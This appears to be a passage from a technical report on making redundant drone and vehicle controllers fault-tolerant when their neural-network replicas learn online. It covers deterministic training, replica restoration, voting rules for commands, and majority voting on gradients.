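Bitwise equality is achievable, and on identical hardware it often adds little overhead. In the experiments of Summers and Dinneen, switching off the routines whose results can vary between runs in a widely used library for graphics processors slowed it by about 15%. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of only 2% for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, a system for training language models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, made its training deterministic from end to end.

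Such guarantees are narrow. PyTorch, a popular training library, guarantees deterministic results only within one release on one platform, and its deterministic mode stops with an error if an operation has no deterministic version. All replicas in a redundant controller therefore have to receive a software update together. The settings also take some care, since the steps for repeatable reinforcement learning in vLLM's *Reproducibility* include removing a fast software component and always using the same method to combine results from different processors.

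Getting identical results from different kinds of processor takes more time. Donaghy and colleagues' reproducible training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than an optimised PyTorch version, depending on the number of machines, mainly because their software enforces one order of addition everywhere. Rhyner and colleagues reduced the slowdown for a 4-bit number format. With so few digits in each factor, many sums fit into the 24 binary digits of the result without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect them. This held for 99.2% of the matrix results in one training run. Their software checks whether a sum avoids rounding and does an exact recalculation where it can't confirm this. In runs of 200 steps, it kept every parameter and optimiser value identical on AMD and NVIDIA processors. At the larger input sizes they tested, each training step took 11.8 to 60.5% longer than without these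 guarantees.

If a redundant controller runs on mixed hardware, a defect in one processor design would not affect every replica. Requiring replicas to be exactly equal makes the comparison between them very sensitive. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compare training runs bit by bit to find software bugs and hardware faults, because summary figures such as the loss are too noisy to show where two runs diverge. Replicas can make the same comparison during operation by exchanging short checksums of their parameters.

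Most of this work concerns language models in data centres. A control network with a few hundred thousand parameters should be an easier case, since it can train on one processor that always adds numbers in the same order. For a drone, timing is probably the harder part, because data arrive during training.

### Bringing a repaired replica back

After a fault, a replica needs a fresh copy of everything that affects its next step. In an ordinary redundant controller, the vote provides much of this. Evangelisti and colleagues point out that a replica with a passing fault can overwrite its wrong values with the voted ones and continue. A vote on a drone's commands does not correct the learned parameters, so the replica has to get those from its peers.

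Over a network running at one gigabit per second, the copy takes longer than a control period to transfer. The 262,144 parameters between the hidden layers of the Zurich policy, stored in 32 bits each, take up about 1 megabyte, and the Adam optimiser's two running averages bring the total to 3.1 megabytes. Sending this takes at least 25 milliseconds, even without the flight data. If the healthy replicas keep training during the transfer, the copy mixes old and new values or is out of date when it arrives.

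One solution is to pause training in all replicas until the transfer is complete, during which the drone keeps flying on its current policy but does not adapt. The alternative is to copy a saved state and then repeat the updates made since it was saved. Djambazova and Andreev (2023), in *Redundancy Management in Dependable Distributed Real-Time Systems*, describe two established ways to give a spare computer the state it needs. A cold spare reads the state from a stored log after the main computer has failed, while a warm spare receives regular updates beforehand. The patent *Equalization in redundant channels* describes a related procedure in which a suspect channel receives the history of the unaffected channels in chronological order, over links that redundant systems usually already have.

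Repeating the updates gives an identical replica only if training is reproducible to the last bit. The returning replica must also train faster than the others, or it never catches up. If its saved state is 100 updates old and it trains at twice their speed, it catches up after they have made another 100 updates.

The most serious danger is copying from a corrupted replica. Suppose replica 3 fails visibly while replica 1 has a wrong parameter that matters only in a strong crosswind. In calm air the commands of replicas 1 and 2 agree, so both seem healthy. If the system restores replica 3 from replica 1, two of the three replicas now contain the wrong parameter, and in a strong crosswind they outvote replica 2, the only healthy one. Without the repair, replicas 1 and 2 would have disagreed, and the system would at least have detected a problem.

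Before copying a replica, the system should therefore compare the complete states of the two remaining replicas, not just their commands, and proceed only if they match. If they differ, the system has no majority to identify the correct one and needs an older saved state. It should also check the restored replica, because a stuck bit in that replica's memory would corrupt the new copy as it did the old one.

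When instances learn separately, restoring one by copying another makes the two identical, so they will then vote alike whether they are right or wrong. Each instance needs its own saved states to preserve the differences between them.

### An older form of the problem in flight control

Flight-control engineers ran into the problem with separate learning long before neural networks. Many controllers contain an integrator, which adds up the error over time to correct a persistent deviation. It is a very simple memory built from experience, and it drifts if its output doesn't affect the error it measures.

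Suppose that a voter passes on the command of channel A, which holds the drone at exactly the target height according to its own altimeter. Channel B's altimeter reads 0.1 metres higher, well within its specification, so channel B measures a constant error of 0.1 metres. If its integrator changes the thrust command by 0.5 metres per second squared for every metre-second of accumulated error, the command drifts by 0.05 metres per second squared each second. After 20 seconds it differs from channel A's command by 1 metre per second squared, and a voter with that tolerance would exclude channel B even though it has no fault.

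Stengel, in *Some effects of bias errors in redundant flight control systems*, analysed the case where several channels act on the aircraft together. The aircraft responds to the sum of their commands, which behaves well, but the individual commands are not controllable. If one rises and another falls by the same amount, the aircraft's response doesn't change, so no feedback corrects the difference. Small constant errors can then drive the channels apart until the failure detection shuts down a healthy channel (a nuisance trip) or the commands reach their limits and the system locks up.

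The patent *Integrator management for redundant active hand controllers* describes a mechanical version. Two motors turn the shaft of a pilot's control stick, and each has a controller that integrates its own position error. The shaft has only one position, so the two integrators can't both bring their errors to zero. Electric actuators have a similar problem, and *Robust equalization of multi-lane electromechanical actuators* lists sensor drift and mismatched components among the causes. The motors then push against each other, which wastes effort and strains the mechanism.

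The remedies are forms of equalisation, which keeps redundant channels close together by exchanging information between them. Stengel found that combining the sensor inputs before they reach the control computers prevents divergence caused by sensor bias. Connecting the channels to one another limits the divergence caused by every kind of constant error. However, a faulty channel can then pull healthy ones into error, so the designer has to limit how much any channel can influence the others.

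### Learning from actions the group chose

An outvoted learner is in much the same position as the integrator in the unselected channel. It has to learn from the results of an action it would not have taken. Some methods allow this in principle. Engineers call this off-policy learning because the data come from a policy other than the learner's own.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well a learner does when it trains on another learner's data. They trained pairs of learners on video games, using Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. In each pair, the active learner chose all the actions, and the passive learner trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in its starting parameters. The passive learner generally failed to learn the game adequately, although the same data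 were sufficient for its partner. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than 75% of the game states, on average across 57 games.

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to actions that rarely appear in the data. A network estimates the value of such actions from similar cases, and some of its estimates are too high. An active learner soon tries an action it overrates, receives a poor reward and lowers the estimate. The passive learner may overrate an action that the active learner never tries, so nothing in the data corrects the mistake. More training on the same data made the passive learner worse. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training continued.

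If every two of three instances disagreed in 75% of states, a voter would have no majority in at least a quarter of states. Each of the three pairs would agree in 25% of states, so at least two instances would agree in at most 75% of states, and in the rest all three would choose different actions. Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, which learn from fixed examples, disagreed far less. The games result shows that shared data alone do not make learners agree, but the figure probably overstates the problem for a vehicle, because some actions in a game are nearly interchangeable and a drone's thrust can vary slightly without harm.

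The failure also occurred when both instances started from identical parameters. In a variant of the experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one learner and copied it. The original then kept playing without learning, while the copy trained on the resulting data. Although the copy began with a good policy, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. A controller that is competent at take-off could thus get worse by training on flights that another policy controls.

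Data from its own play helped the passive learner most. When such data made up 10 to 20% of the total, the gap to the active learner shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. These figures come from four games.

In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained a larger group of ten learners that shared all their data. The learners took turns playing one whole episode at a time, so each produced about a tenth of the data. The researchers compared them with a single learner trained on the same amount of data, using 55 video games and four tasks in which a simulated body learns to move. The individual members of the group did worse than the single learner in most of the games and in three of the four movement tasks, a result the researchers call the curse of diversity.

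To check the cause, they trained pairs in which one learner played 90% of the episodes and the other 10%, while both learned from the same data. The one that played less did much worse, and the gap was about as large as that between a group member and a single learner. A 10% share was too small in this test, although Ostrovski and colleagues found that shares of 10 to 20% were clearly better than none.

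After training, Lin and colleagues combined the members by majority vote in the games and by averaging their commands in the movement tasks. In many cases, but not all, the group matched or beat the single learner even though its members were individually weaker. Voting can therefore hide that each instance has become less competent. This matters for a controller with three instances, because after one fails, only two weakened instances remain.

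Neither experiment used a vote during training, so the results apply only indirectly to a voted controller. In a group of three, an instance tests its own choice whenever its command matches the one the voter passes on. As long as the instances mostly agree, nearly all the data resemble what each would have produced alone. If one begins to drift, it tests its own choices less often, its estimates become less reliable, and it may drift further. This risk is probably greatest for an instance that has just recovered from a fault, since it already disagrees with the others.

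The harm from passive learning also depends on the learning method. Pan and colleagues' drone improves its policy in flights simulated with its corrected physics model, rather than estimating the value of actions from flight data. Each of three such instances could practise its own commands in simulation, so passive learning would be less harmful to the policy. However, the model's corrections would still be based on situations that the voted commands had produced, and an instance whose commands differed from the voted ones would practise in conditions for which the model has little data.

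### Keeping separate learners close enough to vote

An engineer could let the instances take turns controlling the machine. With three instances, each would produce a third of the data. In the tandem experiments, smaller shares than this helped, and a larger share closed the gap. But the machine would then follow one instance at a time without a vote, so a fault in that instance would reach the motors.

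Sharing part of the network avoids this. In Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments, a passive learner that used the active learner's network and trained only its own last layer played as well as the active learner. Lin and colleagues found a similar benefit in their groups, but the members then voted more alike and voting helped less. In a redundant controller, one corrupted parameter in the shared layers could also affect every instance.

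Lin and colleagues got better results by keeping the networks separate and training each one to predict the other members' estimates in addition to making its own. This improves each network's internal representation of the situation, but only its own estimates determine its actions. With a memory of 200,000 steps, the method reduced the shortfall of individual members in the simulated humanoid task from roughly 3,000 points to about 500. Combined with voting or averaging, it gave the best overall results in both the games and the movement tasks. It increased the number of parameters in the game-playing networks by at most 5%. In a redundant controller, however, the instances would have to exchange their estimates throughout training, so a corrupted instance could feed wrong targets to the healthy ones.

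The closest counterpart of equalisation is to train an instance to imitate the others' outputs. Ostrovski and colleagues tried this with the passive learner, and the gap shrank considerably and closed entirely in some games. A voted controller could do the same with little effort, because it already records the voted command in every period. The instances would then stay close enough for the voter to compare them. But if the majority has learned something harmful, imitation trains the dissenting instance to repeat it.

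## Voting on control commands

In every control period, the voter must turn three commands into one. It has no independent measure of the right thrust or steering angle, so it can only compare the commands with one another. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, therefore treat correctness and agreement separately in their reliability model. The third premise, that the voter can tell correct commands from wrong ones, holds only where agreement is good evidence of correctness. Aysan, Dobrin and Punnekkat, in *A Cascading Redundancy Approach for Dependable Real-Time Systems*, list what designers usually assume: healthy replicas deliver their values within a known range and time interval, wrong outputs never help to form a consensus, and the voter does not fail.

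### Ways to combine three commands

Suppose that three instances command thrusts of 9.8, 9.9 and 14 metres per second squared, and that the last comes from a corrupted learner.

An exact majority vote outputs a command only if at least two instances produce it bit for bit. Here it finds no majority, because the two healthy instances trained separately and their commands differ by 0.1. It is the best rule for identical replicas, because it masks any fault in one replica and, as Butler points out, any deviation from the majority shows which replica is faulty.

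A tolerance vote counts commands as equal if they differ by no more than a set amount. If the tolerance is 0.5 and the commands are 9.8, 9.9 and 14, the first two form a majority and the voter rejects the third. The rule is ambiguous for the commands 9.6, 10.0 and 10.4, because the middle one agrees with both of the others, which do not agree with each other. *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, by Kim, Vouk and McAllister, gives an example in which all the outputs agree but most are wrong. Five programs return 3.4, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.3, which all count as equal if the tolerance is slightly above 0.1. If the correct answer is 3.5, give or take 0.1, only the first program is right, and a random choice among the five is correct one time in five.

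The median is the middle command, here 9.9. Butler explains that it masks a single fault because the middle command either comes from a healthy instance or, if it comes from the faulty one, lies between two healthy commands. The median always exists and needs no tolerance, so it gives no warning when two instances have failed. It also does not show which of the outer commands is wrong.

The mean of the three is 11.2, which would accelerate the drone upwards at 1.4 metres per second squared. As with the federated robots' parameters, averaging reduces the error but does not remove it. Every voting rule needs a separate check for NaN. Computers treat any "greater than" comparison with NaN as false, so a voter that excludes a command only when its distance from the others exceeds the tolerance would keep a NaN command.

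Weighted voting gives more influence to instances with a better record. Wu, Rubaiyat and colleagues (2018), in *Model Fusion*, combined three steering networks from Udacity's open self-driving-car project by this formula:

θ = (θ₁/ε₁ + θ₂/ε₂ + θ₃/ε₃) / (1/ε₁ + 1/ε₂ + 1/ε₃)

Here θ₁ to θ₃ are the steering angles and ε₁ to ε₃ are the networks' typical errors on earlier data. Weighting alone would still let a bad command affect the result, so the voter first excludes a network whose angle is too far from both of the others. The researchers added simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in brightness and contrast to road images. One network did badly in snow and another in fog, but the combined error was 40% lower than the average error of the three and also lower than that of the most consistent network. The networks did not learn during the test, and they computed angles for recorded images, so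 a wrong angle never affected the next image. If two networks are wrong, the scheme reports a double error, but Wu and colleagues do not say how the car should then steer.

When the outputs are discrete, the weights can come from probabilities. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, weight the votes of several traffic-sign recognisers, and Kim and colleagues choose the output most likely to be correct given each program's reliability. Suppose an instance that is right 99% of the time votes for left, while two that are right 90% of the time vote for right. If there are only two options and errors are independent, the likelihoods are 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0099 for left and 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081 for right, so the single instance wins. In tests with 20 independently written versions of an avionics program, choosing the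 most likely output did better than majority voting, even though the versions often failed on the same inputs. However, an online learner's record describes parameters that it has since changed, so an instance with an excellent record would still have the most influence just after a fault had corrupted it.

| Rule | Masks | Only detects | When there is no majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact majority | Any fault in one of three replicas | Several faults, if the wrong outputs differ | No command |
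| Agreement within a tolerance | One command outside the band, if the other two agree | Three commands that are all far apart | No command |
| Median | One fault, if every command between two healthy ones is acceptable | Nothing, unless the designer adds a threshold | Passes on the middle command |
| Mean | Nothing | Nothing, unless the designer adds a threshold | Passes on the mean |
| Weighted average with exclusion | One command far from the other two | Three commands that are all far apart | No command |

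### Two instances or three

With two instances, a vote can detect a fault but cannot mask it, so the machine has to stop. If each instance works throughout a mission with probability 0.99, both do so with probability 0.98. The pair therefore stops in about 2 missions out of 100, whereas a single instance fails in 1, but nearly all of the pair's failures lead to stops instead of wrong commands. This trade-off suits a factory robot that can halt, but not a drone.

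In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) tested pairs of neural networks on 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The system accepted a digit only if both networks named it. Networks A and B share one design but store intermediate values with different numbers of bits, and C has a simpler design. A false positive is a wrong digit that the system accepts.

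| System | True positive | False positive | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 99.58% | 0.42% | – |
| B alone | 99.51% | 0.49% | – |
| C alone | 98.40% | 1.60% | – |
| A and B must agree | 99.33% | 0.21% | 0.46% |
| A and C must agree | 98.23% | 0.19% | 1.58% |
| Sum of A's and B's outputs | 99.63% | 0.37% | – |

Requiring A and B to agree cut A's wrong answers from 42 to 21, but it also suppressed 25 correct ones. If the two networks had failed independently, both would have been wrong on about 0.2 images in 10,000, and the vote would have removed nearly every error. Adding their outputs gave the most correct answers, but this method cannot return an undecided result, and it left 37 errors.

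Doran and Reif describe their designs as naive, and the networks did not learn during the test. A digit reader can also leave an image undecided with little harm. If a drone's voter handled 50 commands per second and were undecided equally often, then about once every four seconds it would have no command to pass on.

A group of three becomes such a pair once the system excludes a faulty instance. A fourth instance helps if the system excludes the first faulty instance before a second one fails. Otherwise the vote can split two to two. In Butler's example, two healthy computers report that it is time to release a parachute and two faulty ones report that it is not, so the voting logic could easily choose the wrong answer.

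The designer has to decide in advance what the voter should do when there is no majority. It can repeat the last command, pass on the median or hand control to a simpler backup. Repeating the last command works only briefly. If an error in thrust accelerates a hovering drone at 0.5 metres per second squared, the drone moves 2.5 millimetres in a tenth of a second and one metre in two seconds.

### How wide the tolerance should be

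Suppose that the thrust commands of healthy, separately trained instances follow a normal distribution around a common value, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second squared. With a tolerance of 0.5, two healthy instances disagree in 7.7% of control periods, or about four times a second. With a tolerance of 1.0 they disagree about once every 50 seconds, and with 1.5 about once in two days of flight. (Successive commands resemble one another, so real disagreements would come in clusters.)

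A wide tolerance delays detection of a slowly corrupted instance. If its command drifts by 0.05 metres per second squared each second, it leaves a band of 0.5 after about 10 seconds and a band of 1.5 after about 30. If the drift stops at 1.4, a voter using the wider band may never detect it. A voter that averages all commands inside the band would pass on a third of this error.

The designer can avoid this by taking the median as the command and using the tolerance only to decide which instance to exclude. Butler describes flight-control systems that work this way. With a wide tolerance, the median still keeps bad commands out at first, but the faulty instance continues to count as healthy, and the median may be wrong when a second instance fails. Butler warns that a faulty channel can go undiagnosed for a long time if its output stays constant at a value between those of two good channels.

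Timing differences also take up part of the tolerance. If the instances read their sensors up to one control period apart, their commands can differ by up to the period multiplied by the command's fastest rate of change. For a period of 20 milliseconds and a thrust command that can change by 50 metres per second squared each second, the difference can reach 1.0 metre per second squared. A sudden change of flight mode breaks this bound and can make a healthy channel look faulty. Designers therefore add filters that change the output gradually, which slows the machine's response.

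Butler advises against threshold voting altogether. Engineers find the thresholds by trial and error in tests of the complete system and have to revise them whenever the control law changes. An online learner changes its control law during the flight, so a threshold that suited the policies at take-off may not suit them an hour later.

It helps to exclude an instance only after repeated disagreement. The voter can reject a bad command at once, then wait to see whether the fault persists. According to Butler, waiting even a few minutes before declaring a fault permanent does not reduce the reliability of a typical redundant system. Because a learner keeps training, it may recover during that time, or its disagreement may grow.

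### Two ways round an obstacle

Even with a well-chosen tolerance, voting can fail when more than one action is right. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle ahead by steering at −20° (left) or +20° (right). One healthy instance chooses −20° and the other +20°, while the third has failed and outputs 0°. Both the mean and the median are 0°, so the car drives into the obstacle. A tolerance vote with a band of 5° finds no majority, which reveals the problem but leaves the car without a command.

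As in Butler's argument, the median lies between two healthy commands, but this protects the car only if every command between two acceptable ones is also acceptable. That holds for thrust in a hover but not for steering round an obstacle. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a textbook chapter on software fault tolerance, calls cases like steering "multiple correct results". Its example is an equation with several solutions, where even a single method may find different ones from different starting points. The equation x² = 400 has the solutions −20 and 20, but their mean is not a solution. Learners that start from different parameters may similarly settle on different sides of the obstacle.

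Identical replicas avoid the problem because the healthy ones choose the same side. Instances that learn separately can vote on whole plans instead. Each instance proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the voter selects one path without blending it with the others. This prevents a compromise, but no path has a majority because each of the three instances proposes a different one. If the voter chooses the path closest to the others, it selects the failed instance's straight path, which differs from the others by 20° + 20° = 40° in total, while the left and right paths differ by 60° each. Voting on whole plans becomes useful if every instance also checks the other paths for collisions. Both healthy instances would then reject the straight path and accept the other two.

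The voter can also keep its previous choice. Once the car has begun to pass on the left, the voter keeps to the left until a clear majority of instances vote against it, which stops the car from swerving between sides. This method does not help with the first choice, and it can be dangerous if a pedestrian steps into the chosen gap. The instance that voted for the right must also supply a command for passing on the left, so the voter must send its choice to every instance.

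Another repair is to vote on discrete options first and combine angles only within the winning option. Some driving policies already have suitable outputs. The one in *TakeAD* (2025) includes a part that selects among nine settings for steering, five for the throttle and two for the brake. But if each instance names only its favourite, left, straight and right receive one vote each. Rosenblatt (1997), in *DAMN*, describes a navigation system for mobile robots whose modules vote on each of the possible actions, so that the system can select one without averaging. Suppose that the three instances score each direction from −1 to +1:

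| Instance | −20° | 0° | +20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy instance 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Healthy instance 2 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Failed instance | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 0.5 | −1 | 0.6 |

The car passes on the right. The failed instance can decide whether the car goes left or right, but it cannot outweigh two strongly unfavorable scores for driving straight ahead, provided that the voter limits every score to this range. This is probably the best of the repairs, although it requires accurate scores for actions that an instance would not choose itself, which the passive learners of Ostrovski and colleagues often overrated.

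The options also have to be complete manoeuvres. Suppose the car is approaching an obstacle. One healthy instance outputs "left, no braking", the other outputs "straight, braking", and the failed instance outputs "straight, no braking". In separate votes on steering and braking, "straight" and "no braking" each win by two to one, so the car hits the obstacle. With the settings in *TakeAD*, a vote on complete manoeuvres would have 9 × 5 × 2 = 90 options.

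Reducing the number of options makes agreement easier to reach but less informative. If two failed instances each pick one of eight wrong options at random, they agree one time in eight. With only one wrong option, they always agree, which Kim and colleagues call a real safety problem for voting.

### Correct programs on opposite sides of a threshold

Ordinary programs can also disagree when none of them has a fault. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, studied programs that different teams write for the same task. They showed that nothing can guarantee consistent decisions when such programs compare the results of finite-precision calculations.

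Suppose a drone starts to land when its height falls below 2 metres. From the same sensor readings, one program calculates 2.0001 metres and two calculate 1.9999. The first keeps cruising while the others begin to land, so their commands differ by far more than any sensible tolerance. The two landing programs still agree, but if they then calculate speeds on opposite sides of a second threshold, all three programs produce different commands. Each command may be acceptable, but the voter has no majority.

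Rounding the values before comparing them still separates some that are nearly equal. To one decimal place, 1.9999 and 2.0001 both become 2.0, but 1.9499 becomes 1.9 and 1.9501 becomes 2.0. No other rule can work either if each program applies it alone. The rule would have to give any two neighbouring numbers the same result, so it would treat 1 like 2, 2 like 3 and so on, until every number had the same result and the comparison was useless. The programs could exchange their values and agree on one before each comparison, but this is impractical according to the textbook chapter.

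How long the disagreement lasts depends on what the programs store. Programs that use only current readings agree again once the height moves away from 2 metres, and programs that store the flight mode but keep checking the height recover a little later. If one program makes a lasting decision, such as permanently ignoring a sensor that the others still use, their outputs may differ indefinitely. The chapter's only practical advice for this case is to switch to a backup or a fail-safe system. An online learner makes many lasting decisions. For example, if one instance discards a flight record as an outlier and the others train on it, the difference remains in their parameters.

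The policy network itself usually causes less trouble, because in most control networks a small change in the parameters changes the command only slightly. The danger is in the surrounding software, which switches flight modes, selects training data or picks the option with the highest score. The obstacle example involves such a choice, between left and right options with almost equal scores.

Brilliant and colleagues proposed that each program send a warning when a value is close to a threshold, so that the voter temporarily ignores that program's output. Near 2 metres, however, all three programs may send the warning at once, leaving the voter no outputs to compare. Titolo, Moscato and Muñoz (2020) describe tools that generate programs and verify that rounding errors do not make those programs take the wrong branch. These tools would not remove the differences that arise from separate learning.

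### Protecting the voter

Aysan and colleagues mention two traditional ways to guard against a faulty voter. Engineers can build the voter as a simple electronic circuit with few parts that can fail, or distribute it over several units, as Lyons and Vanderkulk did by using three copies. Ulbrich, Hoffmann and colleagues (2012) object in *Eliminating Single Points of Failure in Software-Based Redundancy* that three voters produce three results, which then need another vote.

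The final vote can be mechanical. In the systems Butler describes, each channel supplies part of the force on an actuator, healthy channels overpower a failed one, and feedback corrects the remaining error. This requires several motors on the same shaft or control surface, but a small quadrotor usually has only one motor per rotor.

Ulbrich and colleagues keep a single voter and make its errors detectable. Each replica multiplies its command by a large constant and adds its own signature. For example, if the constant is 1,009 and the thrust is 98, in tenths of a metre per second squared, replica 1, with the signature 5, sends 1,009 × 98 + 5 = 98,887. Replica 2, with the signature 12, sends 98,894. Whenever the two thrusts are equal, the messages differ by 5 − 12 = −7, so the voter can compare commands without decoding them. A flipped bit in either message changes this difference. The replicas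 also add a cycle counter, which exposes outdated commands. The voter then combines the difference with the winning command. If a fault has sent the voter down the wrong branch of its code, the next component cannot decode the result.

In tests with a quadrotor's flight-control software, plain triple modular redundancy (TMR) left more than 7% of failures undetected. The encoded version left no corrupted results undetected and added about 7% overhead compared with plain TMR. The method is designed for temporary faults such as bit flips, and its replicas must be deterministic. Because sensor readings differ slightly, it uses a tolerance vote for them, in which the replicas first determine which values are close enough together. Engineers could presumably adapt this vote to the commands of separately trained instances.

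A voter that only compares three numbers is easy to protect in this way. A voter that also keeps the car on its chosen side of the obstacle, or weights instances by their record, needs memory, which a fault can corrupt just as it corrupts a learner's parameters.

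## Comparing and correcting training updates

Voting on commands detects a corrupted learner only when its commands are wrong, so it can miss a corrupted parameter that matters only in a strong crosswind, like the one in the earlier example.

Suppose one unit in the drone's policy responds to such winds. Like units in many networks, it outputs zero until its input exceeds a threshold. It outputs 0 in calm air and 0.4 in a strong crosswind. The last layer multiplies this output by a parameter and adds the product to the thrust command. The parameter should be 0.5, but a fault has changed it to 12 in one replica. In calm air, the product is zero in every replica, and the three commands match to the last bit. In the crosswind, the healthy replicas add 0.2 metres per second squared and the corrupted one adds 4.8.

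More training in calm air does not repair the parameter, because its gradient is proportional to the output of the unit that feeds it, and that output is zero while the unit is inactive. If a second replica develops a similar fault during an hour of calm flying, only one replica will still be fault-free when the wind rises.

An engineer can find many faults earlier by comparing the replicas' parameter updates just before or after each training step applies them. In each step, the learner computes a gradient from the flight data, the optimiser turns the gradient into a change, and the learner adds this change to the stored parameters. Replicas can compare results after any of these operations.

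### Voting on gradients

Three replicas with the same parameters and the same flight data compute the same gradient, provided that their arithmetic is reproducible. Suppose that for one parameter two of them get 0.30, while a hardware fault makes the third get −48.0. The average is

(0.30 + 0.30 − 48.0) / 3 = −15.8

In the simplest form of training, each parameter changes by the negative of its gradient times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient of 0.30 lowers the parameter by 0.003, while a faulty gradient of −15.8 raises it by 0.158, about 53 times as far and in the wrong direction. A majority vote returns 0.30. If all three replicas apply that value, even the one with the faulty processor takes the correct step, and its parameters still match the others.

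If no two gradients match, the replicas can skip the update, because missing one training step leaves the policy only slightly out of date. They have to skip the whole optimiser step rather than apply a gradient of zero, since momentum would still move the parameters. A voter on commands can't skip a vote in this way, because the drone needs a command in every control period.

This method comes from distributed training, where many processors train one model. Each computes the gradient for its share of the data, and a central server averages the gradients and updates the model. A single faulty processor can ruin the result. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with processors that sent −100 times their true gradient. If one of 45 processors does so and the true gradients are roughly alike, the average becomes (44 − 100)/45, or −1.24 times the correct gradient, and the update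 makes the model worse.

Their remedy is to give the same data to several processors and take a vote, which they present as an application of von Neumann's old idea. They proved that the server can recover the exact gradient despite s faulty processors only if at least 2s + 1 processors compute each part of it. With two copies and one possible fault, the server may receive 0.30 and −48.0 and cannot tell which is correct. In general, if 2s processors compute the same gradient and s of them report one value while the other s report another, either half could be the faulty one. The server would receive the same messages in both cases, so no method of combining them can identify the correct value. One more copy gives the correct value a majority. For a single fault the minimum is three copies, which is ordinary triple modular redundancy.

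This is fewer than the 3f + 1 participants that replicas need to agree on a sensor reading. A faulty replica may send different gradients to its two peers, but each peer still has a majority from its own correct gradient and the identical one from the other healthy replica. The replicas must still agree on the sensor readings first.

DRACO divides the processors into groups of 2s + 1, where s is the number of faulty processors. All members of a group compute the same gradient, and the server takes the majority result from each group and sums these results. The groups have to be this large because all the faulty processors might be in the same one. With this redundancy, the trained model is identical to the one fault-free training would have produced.

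Correcting more faults takes more computation. In a test with a large image-recognition network and 45 processors, five of them faulty, each gradient needed eleven copies. Computing time per step rose from 1.64 to 20.81 seconds. Total time per step rose proportionally less, from about 30 to 68 seconds, because communication already took much of it.

*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) uses fewer copies by accepting a weaker guarantee. It assigns processors to small groups at random, so that the faulty ones seldom form a majority in a group. If 10% of a large number of processors are faulty, they outvote the healthy ones in 2.8% of groups of three and 0.9% of groups of five. The server takes the majority result in each group, or zero if there is no majority. It then divides these results into a few batches, averages each batch, and combines the averages with a method that tolerates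 outliers, which limits the influence of any remaining wrong votes.

For q faulty processors, the guarantee requires about 3 + 2 log₂ q copies of each gradient, as long as the share of faulty processors stays below a fixed limit. With 16 faulty processors, this is 11 copies, compared with 33 for DRACO, and with 64 it is 15, compared with 129. However, the server recovers only a good approximation of the gradient, whereas DRACO recovers it exactly.

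A controller with three replicas gains nothing from DETOX, because both formulas give three copies for a single fault. The savings appear only in large groups, such as a fleet of vehicles that train one model together.

### When healthy gradients differ

Exact voting requires every replica to process the same data, but engineers often want to split the data among replicas to finish sooner. If three processors with the same parameters each process a third of the flight data, their gradients for one parameter might be 0.26, 0.31 and 0.36. An exact vote would find no majority, even though all three processors are working correctly.

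*Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the remedies, including coding schemes, which compute gradients redundantly, filtering schemes, which try to keep bad gradients out of the update, and schemes based on blockchains. Filtering usually means replacing the average with a calculation that extreme values cannot dominate, often called robust averaging. The simplest choice is the median for each parameter. If the third gradient becomes −48.0, the median is 0.26, while the average is about −15.8. A trimmed mean drops the most extreme values and averages the rest. The geometric median treats gradients as points in space and finds the position with the smallest total distance to them.

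These methods need no duplicate calculations, but their guarantees are weaker. According to Rajput and colleagues, some guarantee only that the result points roughly in the right direction. The methods also discard good information along with the bad. In one test by Chen and colleagues, with processors that sent reversed gradients, the geometric median never brought an image-recognition network to 90% accuracy, but DRACO did. In the test with 45 processors, the geometric median took about 212 seconds to combine the gradients, compared with about 8 seconds for DRACO's vote.

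Small errors are a bigger problem for a controller. The defective machines that Ma and colleagues examined changed the gradient by about 5% at most. A 5% error turns 0.31 into 0.3255, which is still well between 0.26 and 0.36, so no calculation based on the spread of these values can detect it. An exact vote among replicas would detect it immediately, because every bit has to match.

Robust averaging also requires all the learners to share one set of parameters. If instances start from different random parameters, unit 17 in one network may have the same function as unit 240 in another. Gradients for parameters in the same position then relate to different functions, so their average and median are meaningless. Engineers can therefore use robust averaging for processors that train a common policy on different data, but not for instances that learn separately.

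Taking the median has one advantage over an exact vote. If each processor uses its own sensor and one sensor fails, the gradient from the bad data may lie far from the other two, in which case the median will reject it. This comparison isn't possible when all the replicas train on the same reading.

### Comparing the stored parameters

A vote on gradients would miss the corrupted crosswind parameter because, in calm air, its gradient is zero in every replica, as is the gradient of every parameter that feeds the inactive unit. To detect the corruption, the replicas have to compare the parameter values directly.

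Replicas can compare their training updates with little overhead by using hashes. A hash is a short number computed from all the bits of the stored values, and two hashes almost certainly differ if even one bit does. If two of three replicas have matching hashes, those two are normally the healthy ones. Hashing each layer separately also shows which layers differ. The optimiser's running averages need hashes too.

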